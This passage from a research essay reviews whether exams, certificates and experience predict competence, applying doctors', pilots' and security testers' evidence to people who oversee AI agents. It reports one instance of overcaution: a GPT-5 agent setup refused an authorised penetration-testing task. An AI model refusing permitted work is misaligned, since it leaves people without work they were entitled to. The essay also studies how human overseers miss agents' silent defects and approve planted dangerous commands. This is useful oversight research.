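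Professionals don't necessarily do better on knowledge questions either. For *SECURE* (2024), a set of cybersecurity questions for testing AI models, seven industry professionals and seven PhD students each answered 75 multiple-choice questions. Participants had two to ten years of experience. The students averaged 77.3% and the professionals 72.2%, a difference of about four questions. With groups this small, the students' lead could be luck, but there is no sign that working in the industry gave the professionals an advantage.

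### Practical exams

Most of the certifications in these studies rely on knowledge exams, or the researchers did not separate certifications by exam type. Practical exams should predict performance better, because candidates must do tasks similar to the job. However, no study published in 2020 or later appears to compare holders of practical-exam certificates with other people on the same task.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing IT certifications with measured competence. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, with up to ten hours of active work. They gave each valid finding points for its severity and for how technically difficult it was to find and exploit.

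All ten participants found at least one critical vulnerability, but their scores ranged from 25.4, for three valid findings, to 111.4, for 13. Time spent actively working did not explain the difference. The strongest participants combined automated scanning with careful checks by hand, while weaker ones relied too much on their tools and missed opportunities. A practical exam could test for the habit of checking by hand far better than multiple-choice questions could.

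The participants included holders of practical certificates from OffSec, the company behind the OSAI+ exam. One of these holders had the top score, but had gained an advantage by studying the network from outside before the official start. Lin and colleagues did not set out to compare certificates, and ten people would have been too few to do so. They selected participants after asking about their certifications and published vulnerabilities, so the group probably did not include many weak candidates. To show that their participants were competent, Lin and colleagues cite the earnings of people with these certificates and employers' preference for hiring them, which is the same indirect evidence as in the pay studies.

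The experiment also tested AI agents, and their results show how far knowledge and performance can diverge. *CyberCertBench* (2026) gave AI models questions based on cybersecurity certifications. OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the models with consistently high scores, and the best models met or exceeded the usual human pass mark of 80% on questions for a Cisco certification. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the university network inside five programs that control how a model plans its work and uses tools. With two of them it found nothing, because one refused the task and the other stalled early. With the other three it scored 19.4 (below all ten people), 38.6 (above two of them) and 53.2 (above five).

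The model had the same knowledge each time, but it did far better when the program around it kept a task list, took notes and checked findings before submitting them. Lin and colleagues ran each program only once or twice, so the exact scores are uncertain, and newer models may depend less on the program. People are not language models, but two people who have passed the same knowledge exam could differ in these same habits. If an overseer can ask a model for the facts that a knowledge exam covers, passing the exam shows employers that the overseer has the part of the skill that is easiest to replace.

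A comparison between certificate holders and equally experienced people without a certificate would not need to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a given effect size, d, at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of people required in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For an effect size of 0.5, this gives about 63 people per group. At $2,000 each, 126 participants would cost around $250,000, less than 1% of the cost of developing the Navy's tutor. To find out whether a course had made the certificate holders better, researchers would also have to test people before the course or assign places at random.

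## Doctors and pilots: exams, experience and outcomes

Hospitals record which patients die, and airlines record which new pilots fail their training, so researchers can compare exams and experience with outcomes. Studies of IT certification have mostly not done this. The best available evidence that even a knowledge exam can track competence at work comes from medicine.

### Exam scores and patients' deaths

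American doctors who want certification in internal medicine first complete a residency, usually three years of supervised work in hospitals and clinics, and then take an exam set by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) compared exam scores with patient outcomes for 6,898 hospitalists, doctors specialising in hospital care, who had finished their residencies between 2016 and 2018. The study covered 455,120 hospital stays from 2017 to 2019. The patients had a median age of 79 and were insured by Medicare, the public programme for older Americans.

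The table compares patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter with patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter.

| Outcome | Average for all patients | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower | 3.1% to 13.0% lower |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower | 5.7% to 13.0% lower |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower | 0.4% to 6.7% lower |
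| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | No significant difference | |
| Length of stay | 3.6 days | No significant difference | |
| Consultations with specialists | 1.01 per stay | 2.4% more | 0.8% to 3.9% more |

These differences are relative. Of 1,000 typical patients, about 35 die within a week, so an 8% reduction means about three fewer deaths. Within 30 days, 88 die, so a 3.5% reduction also means about three fewer deaths. The high scorers' advantage therefore seems to arise in the first week and persist through day 30, though the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

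Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, so the result can't be due to high scorers getting jobs at better hospitals. They also adjusted for patients' characteristics, the doctor's years of experience and the calendar year. High scorers might still have had healthier patients in ways the records don't show, but that leaves a much smaller gap in the evidence than the surveys of IT staff do.

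An exam like this is useful partly because deaths are rare. Doctors in the study handled an average of 66 hospital stays each, and only two or three of those patients would have died within a week. An employer could learn almost nothing about one doctor from so few deaths, but the exam score is available on the doctor's first day. Serious AI failures are also rare, so if an AI exam predicted them this well, employers could use it to learn something about an overseer that would take years to learn from the overseer's own record.

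The result is about scores, though, and a certificate usually shows only that someone passed. Gray and colleagues also did not compare certified doctors with uncertified ones. For AI credentials to help employers in the same way, issuers should publish scores.

### Why supervisors' ratings did worse

Residents' supervisors rate them on standard scales called milestones, which cover knowledge, patient care, professionalism and other skills. Gray and colleagues found no association between these ratings and any of the outcomes, even though supervisors watch residents work for years. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings were 2.7% more likely to die within a week than patients of those with low ratings, but the interval ran from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which is meant to measure the same thing as the exam, was not associated with any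 outcome.

In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), Gray says the findings support the view that a good standardised exam is more meaningful than evaluators' subjective judgements. He works for ABIM, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

The ratings may have failed because supervisors use the scales differently. Stanley Hamstra and a colleague, in *Program Effects as a Source of Construct-Irrelevant Variance in ACGME Milestone Ratings* (2025), show that some obstetrics and gynaecology programmes rate their residents' knowledge much lower than exam scores would suggest, while others rate it much higher. Some programmes give a resident the same rating on every skill. If a strict programme's best resident and a lenient programme's weakest both get a 4, the two doctors look equal. Comparing doctors within a hospital doesn't solve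 this, because they may have trained in different programmes. Hamstra and his colleague recommend comparing each rating with the programme's average.

Ratings have done better in other studies. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, a study of surgeons, found that ratings from training predicted how patients fared in the surgeons' early years of practice. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* linked ratings for professionalism and communication to what patients later said about their doctors, although it describes the link to clinical outcomes as less clear. Supervisors therefore probably notice things that matter, but employers can't easily compare one supervisor's opinion with another's. References for AI evaluators are hard to compare for the same reason, and a common exam would avoid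 this problem.

### Doctors' years in practice

Years of practice after training are a poor guide to the quality of a doctor's care. In a systematic review, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) collected 62 evaluations that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the care they gave. In 32 (52%), more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome. In another 13 (21%), they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen (21%) showed no relationship, and two (3%) showed that performance rose and then fell. More experienced doctors did better in only two (3%), and in one of those only on some outcomes.

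| What the evaluations measured | Evaluations | More experienced doctors did worse on some or all outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health and other outcomes | 7 | 4 |

The decline is most consistent for up-to-date knowledge and least consistent for patient outcomes. The strongest of the seven outcome studies, by Norcini and colleagues, covered 39,007 heart attack patients and 4,546 doctors. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor left medical school, after adjustment for how ill the patients were, the hospital, and the doctor's specialty, certification and number of patients. This would add up to about 10% over 20 years, but the standard error of 0.27% means the true yearly figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to 1%.

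Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors form their "toolkits" during training and may not update them regularly. In that case, older doctors may do worse because they learned treatments that later research overturned, not because practising medicine itself makes doctors worse. Younger doctors may also decline less than their older colleagues did, because they trained when medicine had begun to rely more on published evidence and performance reviews.

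The review has other weaknesses. Researchers who found no link with experience may not have reported that result. Many of the studies measured whether doctors followed guidelines, and experienced doctors may sometimes have good reason not to. No study rigorously tested whether experienced doctors are better at diagnosis or complex cases, where Klein's theory would predict an advantage.

The review also doesn't show that early experience is useless. Nearly all of these doctors had already completed their supervised training, so the comparison was between, say, five years of experience and 25. One of the two studies in which performance rose and then fell with experience covered 454 doctors in 15 areas of medicine and surgery, and those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care. The evidence gives an employer hiring AI overseers reason to doubt that a candidate with 15 years'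 experience is better than one with eight, but it doesn't justify hiring someone with none.

### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

American aviation law specifies how much flying experience pilots can replace with training. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing everyone aboard and one person on the ground. The crew had failed to notice that the aircraft was slowing down, then responded wrongly to the stall warning. In response to the crash, Congress required airline first officers (co-pilots) to hold the same type of certificate as captains, which takes at least 1,500 hours of flying. Before that, a typical new first officer had about 300 hours.

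Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept fewer hours from pilots with academic training that would improve safety more than the missing hours. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) set these minimums:

| Route | Flight hours |
| --- | --- |
| Military pilot training | 750 |
| Bachelor's degree in aviation, with at least 60 credits of relevant courses | 1,000 |
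| Associate's degree in aviation, or a bachelor's degree in aviation with 30 to 59 relevant credits | 1,250 |
| Any other route | 1,500 |

Pilots on every route take the same knowledge and practical tests. The FAA justified the military figure by citing the armed forces' strict selection, full-time training and continuous assessment. It estimated that graduates with 60 credits receive more than 600 hours of relevant teaching over several years, which replaces 500 hours of flying. By this estimate, training can replace some experience but takes at least as many hours.

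Pilots who qualify with reduced hours can't serve as captain until they have the full 1,500 hours and at least 1,000 hours in airline operations. A less experienced first officer therefore always flies with a more experienced captain.

The FAA had little evidence that flight hours themselves prevent accidents. It put the cost of Congress's certificate requirement at $6.4 billion, before subtracting the savings from reduced hours, and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for it. It expected the training it added, including a new course and a qualification on the specific aircraft, to produce $577 million in safety benefits at a cost of $313 million. Flying experience may still prevent accidents, since they are so rare that a real benefit would be hard to detect.

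Supporters of the rule have instead pointed to the safety record. According to Flying's *Senate Amendment Could Alter 1500 Hour Pilot Rule*, the main pilots' union argued that no one had died in an airline accident since Congress passed the law in 2010. The union said this before the fatal collision over Washington in January 2025. The argument was already weak, because training changed in the same period and nobody can say how many accidents there would have been under the old rule.

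The FAA has been cautious about extending the reductions. Republic Airways wanted graduates of its training programme to qualify with fewer hours, as military pilots do. The FAA refused because the airline's data did not show that the programme was comparable to military training, AVweb's *FAA Denies Republic Airways 1,500-Hour Exemption Petition* reports. In 2024, Congress gave the FAA until November to set requirements for an enhanced course that airlines could offer to pilots seeking the reduced-hours certificate. The FAA had not published them as of February 2026, according to *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

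### How the two groups did in airline training

Newly hired pilots must complete their airline's own training before they can fly passengers without extra supervision. *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 9,776 pilots hired by five regional airlines between 2015 and 2018. Of those who had finished or left training, 89% finished. The rate was 95.4% for graduates who qualified with 1,000 or 1,250 hours and 91.5% for pilots who qualified through the military. From these figures, the rate for pilots on the 1,500-hour route works out to about 87%. Pilots on the reduced-hours routes also needed fewer extra training sessions.

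The degree programmes may have helped, but age is another possible explanation. Graduates on the reduced-hours route were 28 on average, compared with 34 for all new hires. Among pilots aged 21 to 25, 96.3% finished. The rate was 94.6% for pilots who had graduated from college within the past five years, but only 55.7% for those who had graduated 31 to 35 years earlier. When Smith and colleagues analysed several factors together, age was the strongest predictor of finishing. Many pilots on the 1,500-hour route may have struggled because they were returning to flying or changing careers late, rather than because they lacked an aviation degree.

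Pilots with 750 to 999 flight hours had an even higher completion rate, 95.7%. Airlines can legally hire people with so few hours only if they trained in the military, so the higher rate doesn't show that fewer hours are better. The hours are also uncertain because pilots reported them when they applied, sometimes months or years before the airline hired them.

After simulator training, new pilots fly at least 25 hours with passengers under the supervision of a check captain. The advantage disappeared at this stage, which is the closest measure to the job itself. Neither the route to the certificate nor total flight hours made a significant difference to who needed much more supervised flying than usual. However, pilots who had previously failed more official flight tests needed more supervised flying. This is modest evidence that practical exams predict performance, although a quarter of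 the records did not include past failures.

The results also vary between studies. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016) covered 6,734 pilots hired soon after the rule took effect. Those with 1,500 hours or fewer did better in training and needed less extra supervised flying. So did pilots who had already worked for an airline, which suggests that the type of experience matters more than the total. Before the rule, when airlines could hire people with far fewer hours, one study found that pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours did best, and another found that those with 1,001 to 1,500 did. Pilots with 500 hours or fewer did not do best in either study.

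The sponsors of the 2018 study included regional airlines, their trade association and a university that teaches flying, all of which could benefit from lower hour requirements for graduates. Another sponsor was a committee of the body that accredits flight degrees, where the first author worked. The data came from the airlines' own records, but finishing a training course doesn't show that a pilot will avoid accidents.

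### Applying these results to AI overseers

The doctors had completed years of supervised practice before researchers compared their scores, and even the least experienced pilots hired under the rule had flown for hundreds of hours. A high score might mean much less for someone who had only studied for the exam. In the Navy's 2010 test, knowledge scores predicted troubleshooting well only among recruits who had practised with the tutor. The medical evidence therefore supports using an exam to choose among AI evaluators who have already done the work, but provides little basis for judging whether a newcomer who passes the same exam is ready to start.

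The doctors with high scores may also have been more able before they began their residencies, and the study didn't adjust for this. It shows that scores and outcomes are correlated, but it doesn't establish the claim by Bruce Landon, one of Gray's co-authors, in ABIM's announcement that the exams are "measuring knowledge that directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". If general ability explains the result, hospitals should still prefer high scorers, but making low scorers study harder for the exam would save few lives. Researchers could test this by comparing doctors who had similar scores in medical school but different scores after residency.

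Even if an AI exam worked as well as the medical one, the benefit might be modest. If evaluators in the bottom quarter of exam scores let 100 serious defects through, the same 8% difference would mean that those in the top quarter let 92 through. Nobody has measured the difference for AI. It could be larger, because a patient's survival depends on many things besides the doctor, while a defect in a record is there for the evaluator to find.

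Gray and colleagues' method would take too long to validate an exam for AI overseers. The first doctors in their study finished training in 2016, and the results appeared in 2024. Medicine changes slowly enough for an eight-year-old result to remain useful, and airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades. But developers replace AI models within months, so an exam validated over eight years would probably cover systems that nobody still used. Issuers would need a quicker measure of performance, such as how many planted faults people find in the months after they pass.

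AI employers could copy one part of the pilots' system without waiting for such evidence. The FAA lets well-trained people start with less experience, but limits what they can do and has them work beside someone more experienced. A company could similarly let a newly certified deployer supervise an agent while a senior colleague approves any change to its permissions. But few companies have anyone who has supervised AI agents for long, while airlines have plenty of experienced captains.

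## Experiments and usage data on people overseeing AI

A senior colleague can only catch a new deployer's mistakes if working with AI agents has taught them what to look for. Researchers have begun to study this by giving people AI output with planted faults and counting how many they find. The experiments are small, but unlike the surveys of certified IT staff, they measure detection directly. So far they suggest that skill in the underlying work helps people find silent defects, and that feedback on missed defects may also help, but experience using agents may not.

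### A coding agent with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to build small Python functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. The order varied from person to person.

Participants had to get the code through automatic checks before submitting it. The silently defective code passed these checks, while the visibly failing code did not and came with a comment explaining what was wrong. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

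One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Participants could find the defect by reading the code closely or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants corrected 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far they got in each round.

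| What the participant did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Corrected the defect | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

The last row includes one defect in each round that a participant corrected without going through the earlier steps.

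Participants did some extra checking in more than 90% of tasks, so few defects were missed for lack of any checking. In 23 tasks their checks were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Overseers need to learn to work out what could be wrong with a particular piece of work and which test would reveal it. A course that just tells them to check more would probably achieve little.

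Between the rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. Detection then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, although they did extra checking no more often than before. This suggests that people can improve quickly once they learn what they missed, which is encouraging for training. The increase remained statistically significant after adjustment for task difficulty, which varied widely. The number of participants who corrected a defect ranged from 1 of 12 for the hardest to 9 of 12 for the one involving refunds.

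However, every participant saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice. The estimate of the increase is also imprecise. Treating each task as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 46 percentage points.

Participants may also have become more suspicious. One said that failing a task in the first round made them think there might be "a trap in the questions". Overseers at work usually get no such hint. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people wrongly changed correct code, so it isn't clear whether false alarms also rose, as they did when airport screeners received stricter instructions.

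Programming skill was associated with better detection. Advanced programmers corrected 57% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. However, only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with agentic AI tools had no significant association with detection, but it may still help a little, since a sample of 36 would miss a modest correlation, such as 0.3, more often than not. Employers choosing someone to supervise a coding agent still have better evidence for asking about programming skill than about experience with agents.

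### Confidence without detection

Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to correct (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after they saw their first-round results. They got better at finding defects, but not at knowing when they had missed one. A company that asked its overseers to refer cases to someone else when they felt unsure would hear about few defects like these.

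Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing what they found, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking catches more. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably showed who was about to miss a defect.

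Checking an AI's answers can make people overconfident in them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, people read answers from GPT-4, an older model, and researched them online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Their confidence in its answers rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped them when the model was wrong but did not improve their accuracy overall.

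### After a visible failure

People often say that a failure makes them more careful, but the effect may fade quickly. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their main experiment, one AI user recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between.

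If this is right, a single memorable failure does little to keep people vigilant in the long term, because one success is enough to make them relax again. But the 11 results come from only six people, because each person had the same order of conditions in both rounds. If several of the six were weak programmers, they would have missed most silent defects anyway. The two groups also had partly different tasks, although the gap remained significant after adjustment for task difficulty.

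The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. In the overall comparison, participants caught 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, or 14 of 35, but the two groups' counts, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group caught 2 of 11, and the difference between the groups would no longer be statistically significant under a standard test on the task counts.

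It is also uncertain whether the visible failure made participants more careful. They caught the silent defect 39% of the time when it came earlier in the round than the visible failure, not far below the 50% when it came directly afterwards. The contrast comes mostly from the very low rate, 9%, after a correct task. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems fair. Employers shouldn't assume that an overseer who has seen one failure will stay alert, but they also shouldn't plan around the 9% figure.

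### A faster way to miss the same errors

Better software might help overseers who lack the skill to find errors unaided. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and logs its steps with screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the existing interface and found the log long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

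The second study compared three summaries of what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process. The ranking is tentative because each format came with different tasks, and people took longest with the list.

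For the third study, the researchers built the list into the log, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant step or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers recognised, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
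| Correct answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give only the percentages for the first row, but their published averages imply the counts in the first three rows. Participants recognised the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the old one. The whole improvement in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be due to chance. The time saving is also uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero.

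The new interface helped people find the evidence for each requirement, but that evidence came from the agent's own log. Whenever the log recorded a requirement as met, the researchers marked it as met and participants saw a green tick beside it, even if the log was wrong. The ticks may explain why participants became more confident in wrong answers. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Because they could use a web browser, many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

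Training could fail in the same way. An overseer who learns to review an agent's log faster will do better in a timed exam, but may not catch more errors on the job.

### What frequent users learn

The strongest evidence that people can learn from exposure alone comes from a different task, telling AI-written articles from human ones. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this with 300 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, and reworded some of the AI articles to make them harder to detect. Five people who often used language models for writing judged every article. Their majority vote was wrong only once, although the researchers gave them no training and never told them which articles they had misjudged.

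Four people who did not use language models for writing judged the first 60 articles. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. On the same articles, the frequent users flagged 93% and 4%. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.2 for the frequent users. The first group still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

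The comparison doesn't prove that using the models caused the difference. One frequent user did almost perfectly in an early trial, and the researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. These users used AI for work such as editing and copywriting, so they may already have been unusually attentive to language.

A majority vote of five also hides individual mistakes. On average, each person missed about 13% of the AI articles. One caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-pro's, and none of o1-pro's reworded ones. Another did well with GPT-4o but caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch. This person relied heavily on words that AI overuses and had never used Claude. The other three caught at least 90% of the articles from every model, so the skill can carry over to a different model, but an employer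 couldn't count on that for any one person. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may write differently.

Exposure probably works here because frequent users request the text themselves, so each use gives them a correctly labelled example of the model's writing. People who use an agent get no such labels for its silent defects, which may be why experience with agentic tools did not predict detection among the 36 programmers.

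### Half an hour of training

An experiment with US intelligence analysts comes closer to testing a course. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 analysts to judge whether images were real or AI-generated. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session and then judged 40 more. The trainer showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and pointed out signs such as malformed hands, garbled text and inconsistent shadows.

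The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4 points. The researchers randomly assigned which images each analyst saw before and after the training, so easier images can't explain the improvement. But they trained every analyst, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also tested the analysts straight after the session, so the results don't show how much the analysts would remember a month later.

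Most of the gain was on real images, where accuracy rose by about 14 points. With equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, this implies a gain of only about 4 points on the AI-generated ones. The analysts mainly learned to mistake fewer real images for AI-generated ones. Training had the opposite effect in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Kamali and colleagues review. It raised people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered their accuracy on real faces by 5 points.

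The form of training also matters. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which written checklists, with no example images or feedback, produced no significant improvement. Checklists also added little when software engineers reviewed code for security faults. According to the research Kamali and colleagues review, professional experience with forensics or facial recognition does not reliably make people better at identifying AI images. Analysts' years of service may therefore be a poor substitute for practice with these images.

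Some AI training aims at general literacy instead. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models work scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group. They understood more about data and programming AI, but scored about the same as the control group on recognising persuasion by AI (5.53 against 5.42, well within chance). An employer could cite the higher overall score as a sign of literacy under the EU's AI Act, but the score wouldn't show that staff could find an agent's mistakes.

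None of this training covered silent defects, which may leave no sign as visible as a malformed hand. The results support using short courses with many examples to teach people to spot faults that leave recognisable signs, but provide little evidence about faults that don't.

### Approving and interrupting agents

Outside the laboratory, the best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it asks the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can also let it continue without asking.

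In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people's oversight of AI agents changes with experience. It covered millions of interactions across Claude Code and the company's public API (Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*). New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users (The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*).

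Anthropic interprets experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a change of strategy, so they may not mean that these users notice more mistakes. A new user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while an experienced user who has turned off these requests has to interrupt. Suppose two users each stop the agent ten times in 100 steps. The new user refuses permission five times and interrupts five times, while the experienced user refuses once and interrupts nine times. Their interruption rates differ as much as in Anthropic's data, even though both users stopped the agent equally often.

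The data also don't show which steps were wrong, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate from them. An experienced user might interrupt to correct a mistake or to add an instruction they had forgotten. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten, for example because the agent does their kind of work well.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that did have a right answer, a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

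Repetition seems to have made people worse at this task within a single session. They had plenty of practice approving commands, but almost all of it taught them that approval was safe. This decline is hard to detect in an exam, because candidates expect faults and may finish before their attention fades. An exam for deployers could include a long run of harmless requests before the dangerous one.

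Anthropic had a reason to want this result, because it was promoting an automatic check that replaces most approval requests. It reported that the check blocked 89% of the same commands, but gave no figure for how many harmless commands the check or the testers would have stopped. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone shows little about their judgement, since most commands are safe. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people apparently exercise judgement when they have one substantial decision to make instead of a hundred small ones. A competent deployer could therefore ask for human approval less often and at more important points.

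### How experienced developers check

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all used agents several times a week at work. They set limits for the agent before it started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it in real time, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

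Reviewing the agent's code took developers a lot of effort because they had not written it, so they relied on shortcuts. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also assumed that the agent had followed its plan, skimmed its work for anything odd, and trusted it in areas they did not know well. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. However, one participant read and approved every line in serious projects.

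These shortcuts save time, and much of the code may well be correct. But an overseer who stops checking once the tests pass will miss every defect the tests don't catch. Years of working with agents whose code usually passes and is usually correct could strengthen this habit.

Experience may help more with preventing failures than with finding them. Some of the developers kept lists of things that the agent must never delete, or split large jobs into parts that they could test separately. The detection experiments don't measure this kind of prevention, because participants see the agent's work only after it has gone wrong. A course could teach these methods, and a practical exam could include setting limits for an agent before it starts. However, the interviews don't show how many failures these precautions prevent. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers,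 so their habits may not be typical.

People who know a subject don't automatically know how to oversee AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer themselves, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade too generously, or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops were small and the researchers mainly wanted ideas for better interfaces, but training could plausibly teach subject experts how to decide where to look.

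That knowledge still seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, which doesn't require being a programmer. For example, an accountant who has never used Python may know exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow, and notice when it mishandles the end of the month. Users with little understanding of the task achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software-related jobs and 29% for everyone else.

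This broadly agrees with the experiment on 36 programmers, where skill in the work itself mattered and familiarity with agents apparently did not. But Anthropic counts evidence such as passing tests towards verified success, so a session that ended with a silent defect could count as a success. The model also judged users' understanding partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it. Some of the link between understanding and success may therefore come from how the company measured them.

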